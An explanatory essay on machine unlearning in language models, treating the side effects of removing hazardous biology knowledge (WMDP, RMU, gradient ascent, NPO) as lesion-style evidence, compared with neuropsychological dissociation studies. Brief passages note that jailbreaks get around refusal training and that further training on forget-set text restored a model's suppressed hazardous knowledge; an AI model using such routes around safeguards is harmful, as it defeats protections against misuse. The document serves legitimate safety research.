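# Side effects of knowledge unlearning as evidence on separable abilities in language models

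## What is knowledge unlearning, and why compare it to a brain lesion?

Knowledge unlearning changes a trained language model so that it can no longer use what it learned about one subject but keeps the rest. For example, a developer may want a model that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon but can still explain cell division to a student. Most work on unlearning treats it as a safeguard, but it can also serve as an experiment. If a model loses one subject and still works normally in others, that subject was to some extent separable from the others inside the model. Neurologists have long reasoned this way about patients who lost one ability to illness or injury but kept another.

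### Weights, activations and the missing address

A large language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model takes a stretch of text, computes a probability for each token that could come next, and compares the prediction with the actual next token. The error then passes back through the model and adjusts its parameters, or weights, as Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. The weights are numbers that stay fixed once training ends, and a small model has a few billion of them. They hold everything the model keeps from its training text, from English grammar to the symptoms of anthrax.

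When someone types a question, the model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its own weights to compute new vectors from the old ones. These intermediate vectors are called activations. They are temporary and differ from one question to the next, while the weights stay the same. An unlearning method can therefore change the weights so that only certain inputs, such as passages about pathogens, produce abnormal activations.

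Researchers cannot find and delete a single entry for anthrax in a model's weights, because training does not store each fact in its own place. Each training update changes a great many weights, later updates from unrelated texts change the same weights again, and the model usually learns a single fact from many documents that word it differently. Researchers do have a rough idea of where knowledge is stored. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, which supplies the main example below, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) changed weights only in the MLP blocks of three neighbouring layers, on the grounds that these blocks encode a model's knowledge. But those blocks still contain a vast number of weights, and the model uses them for every other subject too. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists the difficulty of defining and locating the unlearning target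 among the field's main obstacles.

### What unlearning asks for

Liu and colleagues' working definition of unlearning is to eliminate the influence of the chosen targets, along with the abilities that depend on them, while preserving performance on everything else. A stricter definition applies when the target is a known part of the training data. Let $D$ be all the training data, $D_f$ the part to forget and $D_r$ the remainder. A *never-trained control* is a model trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone, so it never saw $D_f$. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as exact when the weights it produces follow the same probability distribution as the control's weights. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on identical data end in different weights. Training a control usually costs too much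 for a large model, so nearly all practical methods are approximations.

Hazardous biology does not fit the strict version because nobody can list $D_f$. A model learns about engineering viruses from an unknown mixture of papers, textbooks, news stories and forum posts. Researchers instead use a *forget set*, a collection of texts or questions that represents the knowledge to remove. Li and colleagues took theirs from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, choosing papers that had been sources for their test questions. The *retain set* represents what the model must keep. They first assembled one from general biology papers, leaving out the forget-set papers and any that matched a list of dangerous keywords. Their method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), scrambles the activations that forget-set text produces. It worked better when the retain set's content was quite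 different from the forget set's, so they switched to Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

With Wikitext as the retain set, little in the procedure specifically protected *neighbouring knowledge*, the harmless material close to the target, which here includes the introductory virology a medical student learns. *Collateral loss* is any drop in performance outside the target, whether in introductory virology, algebra or the ability to write a coherent paragraph. Some collateral loss may be unavoidable if the dangerous and harmless knowledge share representations or weights, a condition known as *entanglement*.

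### Why developers wanted it

Unlearning began as an answer to a legal problem. The idea goes back to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, and it gained ground as European law gave people a "right to be forgotten", the right to have an organisation erase their personal data. An organisation can easily delete a record from a database, but removing the record's effect on a model trained on it is much harder, and retraining a large model for every request is impractical.

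Copyright became a further motive for unlearning once language models could reproduce passages from books and newspapers. Xu and colleagues mention the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over their articles. They also mention a privacy case in which Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, a decision that a court later overturned. In a well-known early experiment in 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. They wanted it to produce no Harry Potter content at all, including content learned from other sources such as blog posts and reviews.

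In the biology example, the purpose of unlearning is to prevent misuse. Developers mostly rely on training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found many prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around refusals. Developers can also filter dangerous texts out of the training data, though a user who can train the model further may put the material back. Li and colleagues propose unlearning as a last step before a company offers a model to the public, so that a jailbreak that gets around the refusals would still obtain nothing useful.

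Unlearning for a privacy request succeeds if it removes the influence of particular records, even if the model could infer the same fact from elsewhere, while preventing misuse requires removing an ability, whatever its source. The comparison with brain damage draws mainly on work aimed at misuse, because that work tries to remove a whole subject.

### How researchers measure the result

The standard test of the targeted knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. (An earlier announcement, Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives 4,157, the size of the first release.) Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability, so it cannot lower its score by refusing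 to answer.

WMDP measures dangerous knowledge by proxy, because a public list of dangerous questions would help attackers. Experts instead wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. The biology part covers the history of bioweapons, the reconstruction of viruses from genetic sequences, and published research on making pathogens more transmissible, among other topics. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and later used them to check the proxy. One model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent support for the proxy. WMDP is still a test of knowledge, so a high score does not mean that a model could plan the many steps of making a weapon.

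To see what survives, researchers usually turn to MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option questions on dozens of school, university and professional subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. Chance is again 25%. Because both tests have this floor, a raw drop in percentage points can mislead, and it helps to compute the *chance-corrected loss*, the share of above-chance accuracy that disappears:

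(before − after) / (before − 25)

Li and colleagues report the scores below for Zephyr-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, after using RMU to target biology and cybersecurity together. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Chance-corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 63.7 | 31.2 | 84% |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 | 45.8 | 0% |
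| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 3% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 11% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 97% |

Scores on virology, which was not meant to be removed, fell proportionally more than scores on the hazardous biology. The overall MMLU score barely reflects this because it averages over so many subjects that one can collapse while the total moves by a single point. The five-point fall in college biology is less reliable evidence, since that part of MMLU has fewer than two hundred questions and five points amount to a handful of answers. Two larger models in the same paper, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, also kept their overall scores but did much worse on virology. All three are open models from around the end of 2023 and are far weaker than current commercial systems, so these scores don't establish whether a stronger model would show the same pattern.

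Multiple-choice tests also miss some kinds of damage. After Li and colleagues applied another method, SCRUB, to Zephyr-7B, the model still scored 51.2% on MMLU, which looks like a moderate loss. But it could hardly hold a conversation. Its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's conversational replies, dropped from 7.33 to 1.43.

Perplexity offers a check that does not depend on questions at all. It measures how surprising a text is to a model, in the sense of how little probability the model gave to the tokens that actually occur. For a text of $N$ tokens,

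$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it. If a model gave each correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were choosing at every step among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the average prediction error, and the rise in that error on retained text is the *retain cost* of unlearning. It picks up slight damage that leaves every multiple-choice answer intact, but it gives no hint of which ability has suffered.

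### A patient who lost animals and kept objects

In 1980 a 23-year-old student, known in the medical literature as J.B.R., was admitted to hospital with herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. The damage was greatest in both temporal lobes. He recovered enough to speak fluently and score at an average level on intelligence tests, although his memory for events was extremely poor. *Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (Warrington and Shallice, 1984) reports how well he identified 96 coloured pictures, half of them animals and plants and half inanimate objects. The two sets had names that were about equally common in speech, yet he identified 90% of the objects and 6% of the living things. His definitions of spoken words showed the same pattern. He defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers" but answered "don't know" for a parrot.

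J.B.R.'s other results do not fit neatly with the idea that the brain keeps living things in one place and objects in another. When Warrington and Shallice asked him to define twelve words from each of 26 categories, he defined ten of the twelve body parts but only two of the musical instruments, and he also did badly on metals, cloth and precious stones. Researchers disagreed about what exactly he had lost. Warrington and Shallice suggested that the damage had affected knowledge of how things look, which matters more for telling a wasp from a fly than for recognising an umbrella. *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming* describes both this theory and a rival one, that evolution produced specialised mechanisms for natural things. A simpler possibility was that J.B.R. had lost whatever was less familiar to him, and Funnell and De Mornay Davies (1996),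 in *JBR*, tested him again to find out whether familiarity could explain the pattern.

Unlearning produces a similar pattern of losses. Zephyr-7B lost hazardous biology and kept most of its college biology, but it also unintentionally lost some ordinary virology. The idea of damaging an artificial network to learn about minds is older than unlearning. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* discusses researchers who lesion small networks to reproduce the deficits of patients like J.B.R.

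In some ways a language model is a better subject than a patient. Researchers can test it before the damage, which they could not do with J.B.R., and they can repeat the experiment on fresh copies. But unlike encephalitis, an unlearning method is designed to preserve the model's performance on some text, called the retain set, while removing the target knowledge. When an ability survives, that may be partly due to this protection rather than to any separation that existed before unlearning.

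To treat unlearning as a lesion, we first have to ask which abilities survive it. A steady MMLU average suggests that many do, but MMLU mixes recall with reasoning. In people, both can survive the loss of language. Mahowald and colleagues point to patients with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all speech and comprehension but can still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about cause and effect. Finding out whether a model's reasoning is similarly independent of the subjects it has learned requires more specific tests.

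The collapse of harmless virology knowledge along with the hazardous kind could mean that both rest on the same representations in the model. It could equally mean that RMU is imprecise and that using Wikitext did little to protect the harmless knowledge.

Unlearning may not remove the target knowledge. Li and colleagues applied RMU to another model, Mistral-7B, then trained it further on the cybersecurity forget set, and its WMDP score recovered. The new training text contained relevant material, so the model may have learned the knowledge again, and the recovery alone does not show that the knowledge had been there all along. But if the knowledge never left the weights, unlearning only kept it from reaching the output, and the comparison with a patient who has lost his knowledge of parrots becomes much weaker.

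## What would a selective loss prove about separate abilities?

Comparing language models' test scores reveals little about the inner workings of any one model. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so ranking a hundred models by mathematics would give much the same order as ranking them by general knowledge. This seems to count against separate abilities, because a single ability could lie behind all the scores. If it does, removing one subject ought to damage everything else.

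### Why test scores rise together

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few hidden variables, or factors, that could account for the correlations among many test scores. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), applied it to 29 models and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors overlapped. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews such studies, reports a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one. Comprehension also had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count.

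The overlap looks larger when more models are compared. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. That factor alone did not fit the data well enough, so they added a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor with 75% of the variance, across 156 models and ten tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the share reaches 90%, though with only 19 models and five tests. That paper also found an exception, since scores on HumanEval, a programming test, barely correlated (0.04) with those on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of its correlations are based on as few as five models, so this result may be due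 to chance.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, could produce the general pattern without any shared ability, because more compute tends to improve everything at once. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) compares 77 models from 21 families, where a family is one design at several sizes. Within each family, the main components of the test scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

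Imagine a developer who puts two networks in one box, one for biology and one for chess, with no connection between them. Each new version of the box gets more compute, split equally. Let $c_i$ be the effect of compute on version $i$, and let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be unrelated luck in training the two networks:

$$\text{biology}_i = c_i + u_i, \qquad \text{chess}_i = c_i + v_i$$

If the effect of compute has a variance of 1 across versions and each kind of luck has a variance of 0.25, biology and chess correlate at 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Deleting the chess network would still leave biology untouched. A low correlation is equally poor evidence that two skills are separate. They might use the same machinery and still diverge across models because some developers train far more heavily on code than others.

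Unlearning studies avoid this problem because they compare the same model before and after unlearning. Both versions have the same size, training data and original training, so none of these can explain why one score fell and another held steady.

### What follows from one selective loss

Neuropsychologists speak of a *dissociation* when damage impairs one ability and spares another. To get from there to a claim about separate parts takes several premises. With A for the lost ability and B for the spared one, the argument runs roughly as follows:

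1. Before the damage, the patient or model could do both A and B.
2. After it, A has fallen and B has not, and the difference is too large to be chance.
3. The damage took something away and added nothing new.
4. If B had relied on the missing part as heavily as A did, B would have fallen too.

So A relies on something that B does not need, or needs much less.

In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Martin Davies discusses subtractivity, the assumption in neuropsychology that damage can remove parts of the mind but not add them. The assumption allows for a patient who uses his remaining parts to do an old task in a new way, but not for one who grows a new part. Neuropsychologists also assume that all healthy people share the same mental architecture, since otherwise studying one patient would reveal nothing about anyone else. Copies of one language model share the same internal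 organisation, but a model from another developer may not, so a dissociation in Zephyr-7B is primarily evidence about Zephyr-7B.

A loss may look selective because the spared test is easier. In 1930 the psychologist Karl Lashley wrote that damage to more than 15% of a rat's cortex seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze, while damage to as much as half left a simpler maze habit intact. Few people would conclude that rats have separate systems for hard and easy mazes. Ceiling effects can also hide damage, since a model that answers 98% of a set of easy questions may lose considerable ability before its score drops. J.B.R., the patient who identified objects much better than animals, named 90% of the pictured objects correctly, so a mild loss there could have gone unnoticed. Living things may also have been less familiar to him, the possibility that Funnell and De Mornay Davies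 retested. Warrington and Shallice had already checked for this in a second patient, a naval officer known as S.B.Y., using drawings with published familiarity ratings. His raw scores were 60% for objects and 13% for animals, and he still did much better on objects after they adjusted for familiarity.

### Why neuropsychologists look for a second patient

In a *double dissociation*, one patient loses ability A and keeps ability B, while another loses B and keeps A. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea in 1955 to address the possibility that one function is just more fragile than another. If A were only more fragile than B, no patient should lose B and keep A.

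Two memory patients show how much the second case can add. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient H.M. could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which all information passed through short-term memory before reaching long-term memory. In that theory, long-term storage needed everything that short-term storage did, plus something more, and H.M. had lost the extra part. Then Elizabeth Warrington found K.F., a man with a head injury who could recall only the first of two digits yet learned new material normally. Davies relates that when she told Tim Shallice, he replied that this was "theoretically impossible". K.F.'s results pushed the field towards theories with a second route into long-term memory.

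Unlearning experiments often show a loss in only one direction, as H.M.'s case did. A model that loses hazardous biology knowledge but can still converse fits the view that answering biology questions requires everything conversation requires, plus more. The reverse case would be a model that cannot hold a conversation but still answers the biology questions. Li and colleagues' SCRUB result came fairly close, since the model lost the ability to converse but kept most of its MMLU score.

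Even two opposite cases can mislead if one patient is more badly damaged than the other. Suppose a lightly damaged copy of a model scores 80% on law and 60% on biology, while a heavily damaged copy scores 30% on law and 50% on biology. The first copy does better on law than on biology and the second does the reverse, which looks like a double dissociation. But the first copy beats the second on both subjects, so a single system could produce all four scores if law scores stay high under light damage and fall sharply under heavy damage. Shallice's remedy was to compare the two patients on each task. In this example, one copy would have to beat the other on law and lose to it on biology. As long as more damage never improves a score, differences in overall severity cannot produce that pattern.

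### Patients who lost objects and kept animals

J.B.R. was one of four patients in Warrington and Shallice's study, all recovering from the same kind of encephalitis and all worse at identifying living things than nonliving ones. He also had trouble with food, identifying 20% of pictured foods compared with 87% of objects. The gap remained when he only had to mime what one does with each item, which rules out a special difficulty in describing food.

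In 1983 and 1987, Warrington and Rosaleen McCarthy described the opposite pattern in two patients, V.E.R. and Y.O.T., who had had large strokes in the left hemisphere. *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (Farah and McClelland, 1991) gives the two patients' scores on a task in which the patient hears a word and points to the matching picture. Warrington and Shallice had used a similar task with three of their encephalitis patients.

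| Patient | Animals (%) | Objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| J.B.R. | 67 | 98 |
| K.B. | 45 | 85 |
| I.N.G. | 80 | 97 |
| V.E.R. | 86 | 63 |
| Y.O.T. | 86 | 67 |

V.E.R. did better than J.B.R. on animals and much worse on objects, which is the pattern Shallice asked for. The comparison is loose, since the experiments used different pictures, and I.N.G.'s 80% on animals is not far below the stroke patients' scores. Still, few neuropsychologists doubted that some abilities had been separated from others, though they disagreed about which ones.

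Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton argued in 1998 for the evolutionary account, in which knowledge is divided by kind of thing because recognising animals and plants quickly mattered for survival. Farah and McClelland had defended the older proposal that knowledge is divided by kind of property, with one store for how things look and another for what they do or are for. They asked 42 students to read dictionary definitions, with half underlining every visual description and half every functional one. The ratio of visual to functional descriptions was 7.7 to 1 for living things and 1.4 to 1 for objects.

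They then built a small network with visual units and functional units but no units reserved for animals or for objects. Damage to the visual units mainly impaired knowledge of living things, and damage to the functional units mainly impaired knowledge of objects. The network could also explain why the patients had often forgotten what animals do as well as how they look. The parts of a concept keep one another active, so when an animal concept loses most of its visual features, too little activity remains to bring back its few functional ones.

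A language model that fails virology questions but passes college biology may have lost its knowledge of viruses, or it may have lost some capacity that virology questions use more, such as handling rare technical words. The researcher chose the label "virology" before the experiment, and the selective loss cannot confirm that the model divides its knowledge the same way.

### Double dissociations in networks without modules

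David Plaut went further in 1995, in *Double dissociation without modularity*. Some patients have more trouble with abstract words than concrete ones, and others show the reverse. S.B.Y. could define 94% of the less common abstract words he was given, such as "malice", but only half of the concrete ones. Plaut trained a network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. A forward pathway produced a first guess, and a loop of further connections refined it. Every connection took part in reading both kinds of word. When Plaut removed 20% of the forward connections, the network became much worse at abstract words than at concrete ones. When he removed 70% of the connections in the loop, concrete words suffered more.

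This happened because concrete words had more features of meaning, which gave the refining loop more to work with and let it make up for a poor first guess, as *Commentary on Thomas* explains. Abstract words depended more on an accurate first guess. Standard reasoning would have inferred a separate module for each kind of word, but the network had no such modules. The double dissociation did correctly pick out two pathways that did different jobs, though it would have been a mistake to label one the pathway for concrete words and the other the pathway for abstract words.

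In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Kim Plunkett argue that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route are only the tails of a bell curve, because if enough copies are damaged at random, a few will show almost any pattern. Davies describes a later large-scale experiment by Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow. They trained a network of about 58,000 connections to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of the connections. They counted a skill as intact at 95% of its original level or better and as impaired at 50% or worse. Regular verbs were intact and irregular ones impaired in 126 copies, and the reverse was true in one.

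Davies replies that this shows only that a double dissociation is not proof, and hardly anyone in the field had claimed it was. The inference is an ordinary one to the best available explanation, so the question is how much more probable the evidence is under one theory than under the other. If $T_1$ is the theory that one system does both tasks, $T_2$ the theory that there are two systems, and $DD$ the double dissociation, Bayes' theorem gives

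$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid DD)}{P(T_1 \mid DD)} = \frac{P(DD \mid T_2)}{P(DD \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

From Plunkett and Bandelow's counts, Davies puts the probability of a double dissociation given a single system, $P(DD \mid T_1)$, at about 1.3 in a million. This is the chance that two damaged copies drawn at random will show one, 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720). A researcher who damages only two copies and finds a double dissociation therefore has good evidence for two systems, provided that two systems would produce it more often than one would. If the researcher instead damages 13,720 copies and reports the best pair, the result is hardly any evidence. The exact odds do not apply to language models, which have over 100,000 times as many connections and lose far more than verb endings, but the warning about searching for the best pair still applies.

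Another worry is that the separate part might be tiny. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the reverse allergy. The same organs digest both foods, and the difference lies in some small chemical detail, but someone who knew no anatomy might infer that the body has two digestive systems. If two abilities share nearly everything, damage to the small remainder can still produce an arbitrarily extreme dissociation. The only good answer I find in the patient literature is to conclude just that some difference exists, and to rely on other evidence for its size.

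Dunn and Kirsner (1988) objected in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, and they returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). They proposed looking for a *reversed association*, in which two scores rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. A researcher could easily try this on a language model by removing biology knowledge at several strengths, removing law knowledge at several strengths from fresh copies, and plotting every copy's law score against its biology score. If the copies differ only in the amount of a single kind of damage, all the points should lie on one rising curve. *State-trace analysis* describes this method of plotting, in which a second curve counts as evidence for more than one process.

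Chater also allows that a single dissociation can be valuable when a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it. For example, if a model had really lost its stock of scientific facts and still reasoned normally, that one case would refute the theory that a model can reason only by drawing on those facts.

### How unlearning differs from a stroke

A stroke destroys whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied. It has no aim, so if the patient's arithmetic survives, that is a fact about how his brain was arranged. Unlearning usually relies on an optimiser, a procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to lower some number that the researcher has chosen. Many methods have an objective of roughly this form:

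$$\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights. The forget term is high when the model can still use the target knowledge, and the retain term is high when the model does badly on the retain set. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the retain term counts. The optimiser adjusts billions of weights to lower both terms.

A toy model shows how much the retain term can affect the result. Suppose a model's score on a text is the dot product of a weight vector and a vector that represents the text. One text belongs to the forget set and one to the retain set. Both text vectors have length 1, and the angle between them measures how much the texts have in common, from nothing at 90° to nearly everything at 10°. The task is to lower the forget score by exactly 1 with the smallest possible change to the weights.

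| Angle between the texts | Drop in retain score, without protection | Drop in retain score, with protection | Size of change needed with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0 | 2 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0 | 5.8 |

Without protection, the loss on the retained text grows with the overlap between the two texts. With protection, the dissociation is always perfect, even when the two texts are almost identical. The same holds for many retained texts unless the forget vector is an exact combination of theirs, which would be rare in a model with far more weights than retained texts. Real networks are more complicated, but the toy model illustrates why a clean dissociation shows only that some change to the weights separates the two abilities. The model need not have been divided that way before.

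The overlap still has detectable effects. The protected change has to be 5.8 times as large at 10° as at 90°, so its size gives some information about the overlap. The protected change also lowers the score of an unprotected third text by about 0.5 if that text lies halfway between the other two at the 10° angle. Abilities outside the retain set are therefore much better evidence than abilities inside it, although an ability may also survive because it resembles something the retain set covers.

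Unlearning can also violate the assumption that damage adds nothing. The optimiser can build a new mechanism, such as one that recognises the forbidden subject and scrambles the answer. The change then suppresses the knowledge without removing it, and the spared abilities were never at risk. Leaving the subject out of training from the start avoids this problem but takes much more compute.

A failure to separate two abilities is harder to interpret than a success. Neuropsychologists have long distrusted joint losses as evidence that two abilities share a system, because one injury can damage two unrelated systems that are close together in the brain. With unlearning, it is also possible that some change to the model would remove one ability and spare the other, but the optimiser did not find it.

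### Putting losses on one scale

A dissociation depends on comparing the drop on one test with the drop on another, and the chance-corrected loss makes the two comparable. On a four-option test, suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy in percent is

$$100k + 25(1-k) = 25 + 75k$$

so accuracy above 25 is proportional to what the model knows, and the chance-corrected loss is the share of known answers that the model has lost.

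Suppose that, on tests where guessing scores 25%, a biology score falls from 65% to 35% and a virology score falls from 35% to 30%. Biology has lost 75% of its score above chance (30 of 40 points), and virology has lost 50% (5 of 10 points). Correcting for chance therefore removes most of the dissociation suggested by the raw losses of 30 and 5 points.

The correction makes the estimated loss less precise. If the virology test has 200 questions, a score of 35% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is a third of the 10 points in the denominator. The 50% loss could easily be 20% or 80%. If the model began near chance on a test, the figure is meaningless. It can exceed 100% if the damaged model develops a habit, such as always answering A, that scores below 25%. The correction also doesn't make an easy test as sensitive as a hard one.

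### What a sound study would control

Some controls follow directly from the objections:

- Remove a second subject by the same method, and compare the two damaged copies on each test, so that overall severity cannot explain the result.
- Test abilities that the retain set did not cover, then repeat the removal with a different retain set. If the spared abilities change with the retain set, the protection is probably doing the work.
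- Repeat each removal with several random seeds and report every run. The criteria for calling something a dissociation should be in place beforehand. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, in *Wanted* (2003), set out such criteria for single patients and ran simulations to see how often a healthy person would meet them by accident.
- Run a relearning test, to check for suppression, and use a never-trained control where one is affordable.

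The study also needs a comparison with random damage of equal size to tell whether the spared abilities are separate from the target or just hard to break. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They studied two small models, one of which activates about a billion parameters at a time. They located the components most involved when the models learned from transcripts of people with two kinds of aphasia, disabled increasing numbers of them, and gave the models items from a clinical language test. The targeted damage produced a more systematic, aphasia-like decline than random damage to the same number of components.

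Two changes to a model can be equal in size by several measures, such as the number of weights changed or the total length of the change. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) set about 1% of a model's weights to zero, choosing the ones most important across English, Chinese and French. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.75 to nearly 3.8 million. When they instead zeroed the top 1% of weights that mattered mainly for one language, the model as a whole kept working. The number of weights changed is therefore a poor guide to the harm. Unlearning also tends to change many weights slightly, so a fairer match would be a random change of the same total length, $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$, in the same layers. A random change of that length may do almost nothing, in which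 case it is worth increasing it until the target score falls as far as it did under unlearning. If the other abilities survive the larger change too, their survival under unlearning is weak evidence that there is anything special about the target.

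## How do the removal methods change a model?

The removal method largely determines what kind of damage occurs. After unlearning, a model may fail a biology question because the right words have become improbable, or because the question now produces meaningless activations. If the developer intervened during training, the model may never have learned the answer.

Most methods start from a trained model and minimize the sum of a forget term and a retain term, the general form given earlier. Xu and colleagues include an optional third term that penalizes moving far from the original weights. In the formulas below, $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights, and $L_F(\theta)$ and $L_R(\theta)$ are the average prediction errors on the forget set and the retain set, calculated as the mean of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

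### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training takes small steps that lower the prediction error. Gradient ascent takes steps that raise it on the forget set, usually with a retain term alongside:

$$\min_{\theta} \; L_R(\theta) - \lambda\, L_F(\theta)$$

The optimiser adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the retain set well and the forget set badly, and $\lambda$ sets how much the forgetting counts. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) calls this combination gradient difference. Some researchers replace $L_R$ with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which penalises any difference between the model's full next-token distribution on retained text and the original model's.

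Gradient ascent looks like training in reverse, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that it does not invert the original process. A model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible token and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. If the correct token has logit $z$ and probability $p$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

This is the size of the gradient from one example with respect to the logit. In ordinary training $p$ rises towards 1, so the gradient shrinks as the model learns the word. Under gradient ascent $p$ falls towards 0, so the gradient grows close to its maximum and stays there. Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because $-\log p$ has no upper limit and making an improbable word even less probable always increases it.

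*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains that gradient ascent can make the right word less likely by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of other words. The lost probability goes to other words, and the objective does not specify which. If gradient ascent works as designed, the damage is a lower probability for certain words in certain contexts.

In practice, gradient ascent damages more than the knowledge it targets. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested it on TOFU, a set of 200 invented author profiles with 20 questions and answers each. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on all the profiles and then tried to remove some of them. They measured success by how closely the model's answers matched those of a model trained only on the remaining profiles. When they removed 1% of the profiles, the match was best after six steps and then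 deteriorated sharply, with or without a retain term. They call this kind of failure catastrophic collapse. The model ends up producing gibberish, which is no closer to the answers of a model never trained on the removed profiles.

In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined where the harm arises in a Llama 2 model of the same size. At each step they took the dot product of two gradients, one for the unlearning objective and one for the prediction error on a chosen text. A negative value means the step makes that text harder to predict. With gradient ascent alone, the values for retained text were about as negative as those for the forget set. They were much larger in magnitude in the early layers than in the middle and later ones. Every text passes through the early layers, so a method aimed at particular output words can damage the model quite generally.

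### Two ways to slow it down

Wang and colleagues blame the collapse on a factor of $1/p$ in the gradient, since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. Tokens that the model has already forgotten get the most weight. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) counteracts this by multiplying each token's term by a power of its own probability:

$$\min_{\theta} \; L_R(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_F\!\left[\, p^{\alpha} \log p \,\right]$$

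Here $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over the tokens of the forget set. WGA mainly affects the tokens that the model predicts most confidently, and stops lowering their probability once they have become improbable. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how soon it stops. The table gives the push on a logit for three values of $p$, with the weight $p^\alpha$ held constant within each step.

| Probability of the correct token | Plain gradient ascent | WGA, α = 0.1 | WGA, α = 5 |
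|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.62 | below 0.001 |

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5 or 7, so the push on a word is almost zero once its probability has fallen to one half. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used 0.1, which is much closer to plain gradient ascent. They instead limited the damage by running at most 50 steps and stopping early once the forget-set error exceeded that of a model trained without biology by a small margin. Two studies that both report results for WGA can therefore have used rather different procedures.

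Zhang and colleagues' remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), comes from a method for training models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They dropped the preferred answers and treated each forget-set passage as a rejected one. If $r$ is the passage's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, the forget term is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_F\!\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

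and its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

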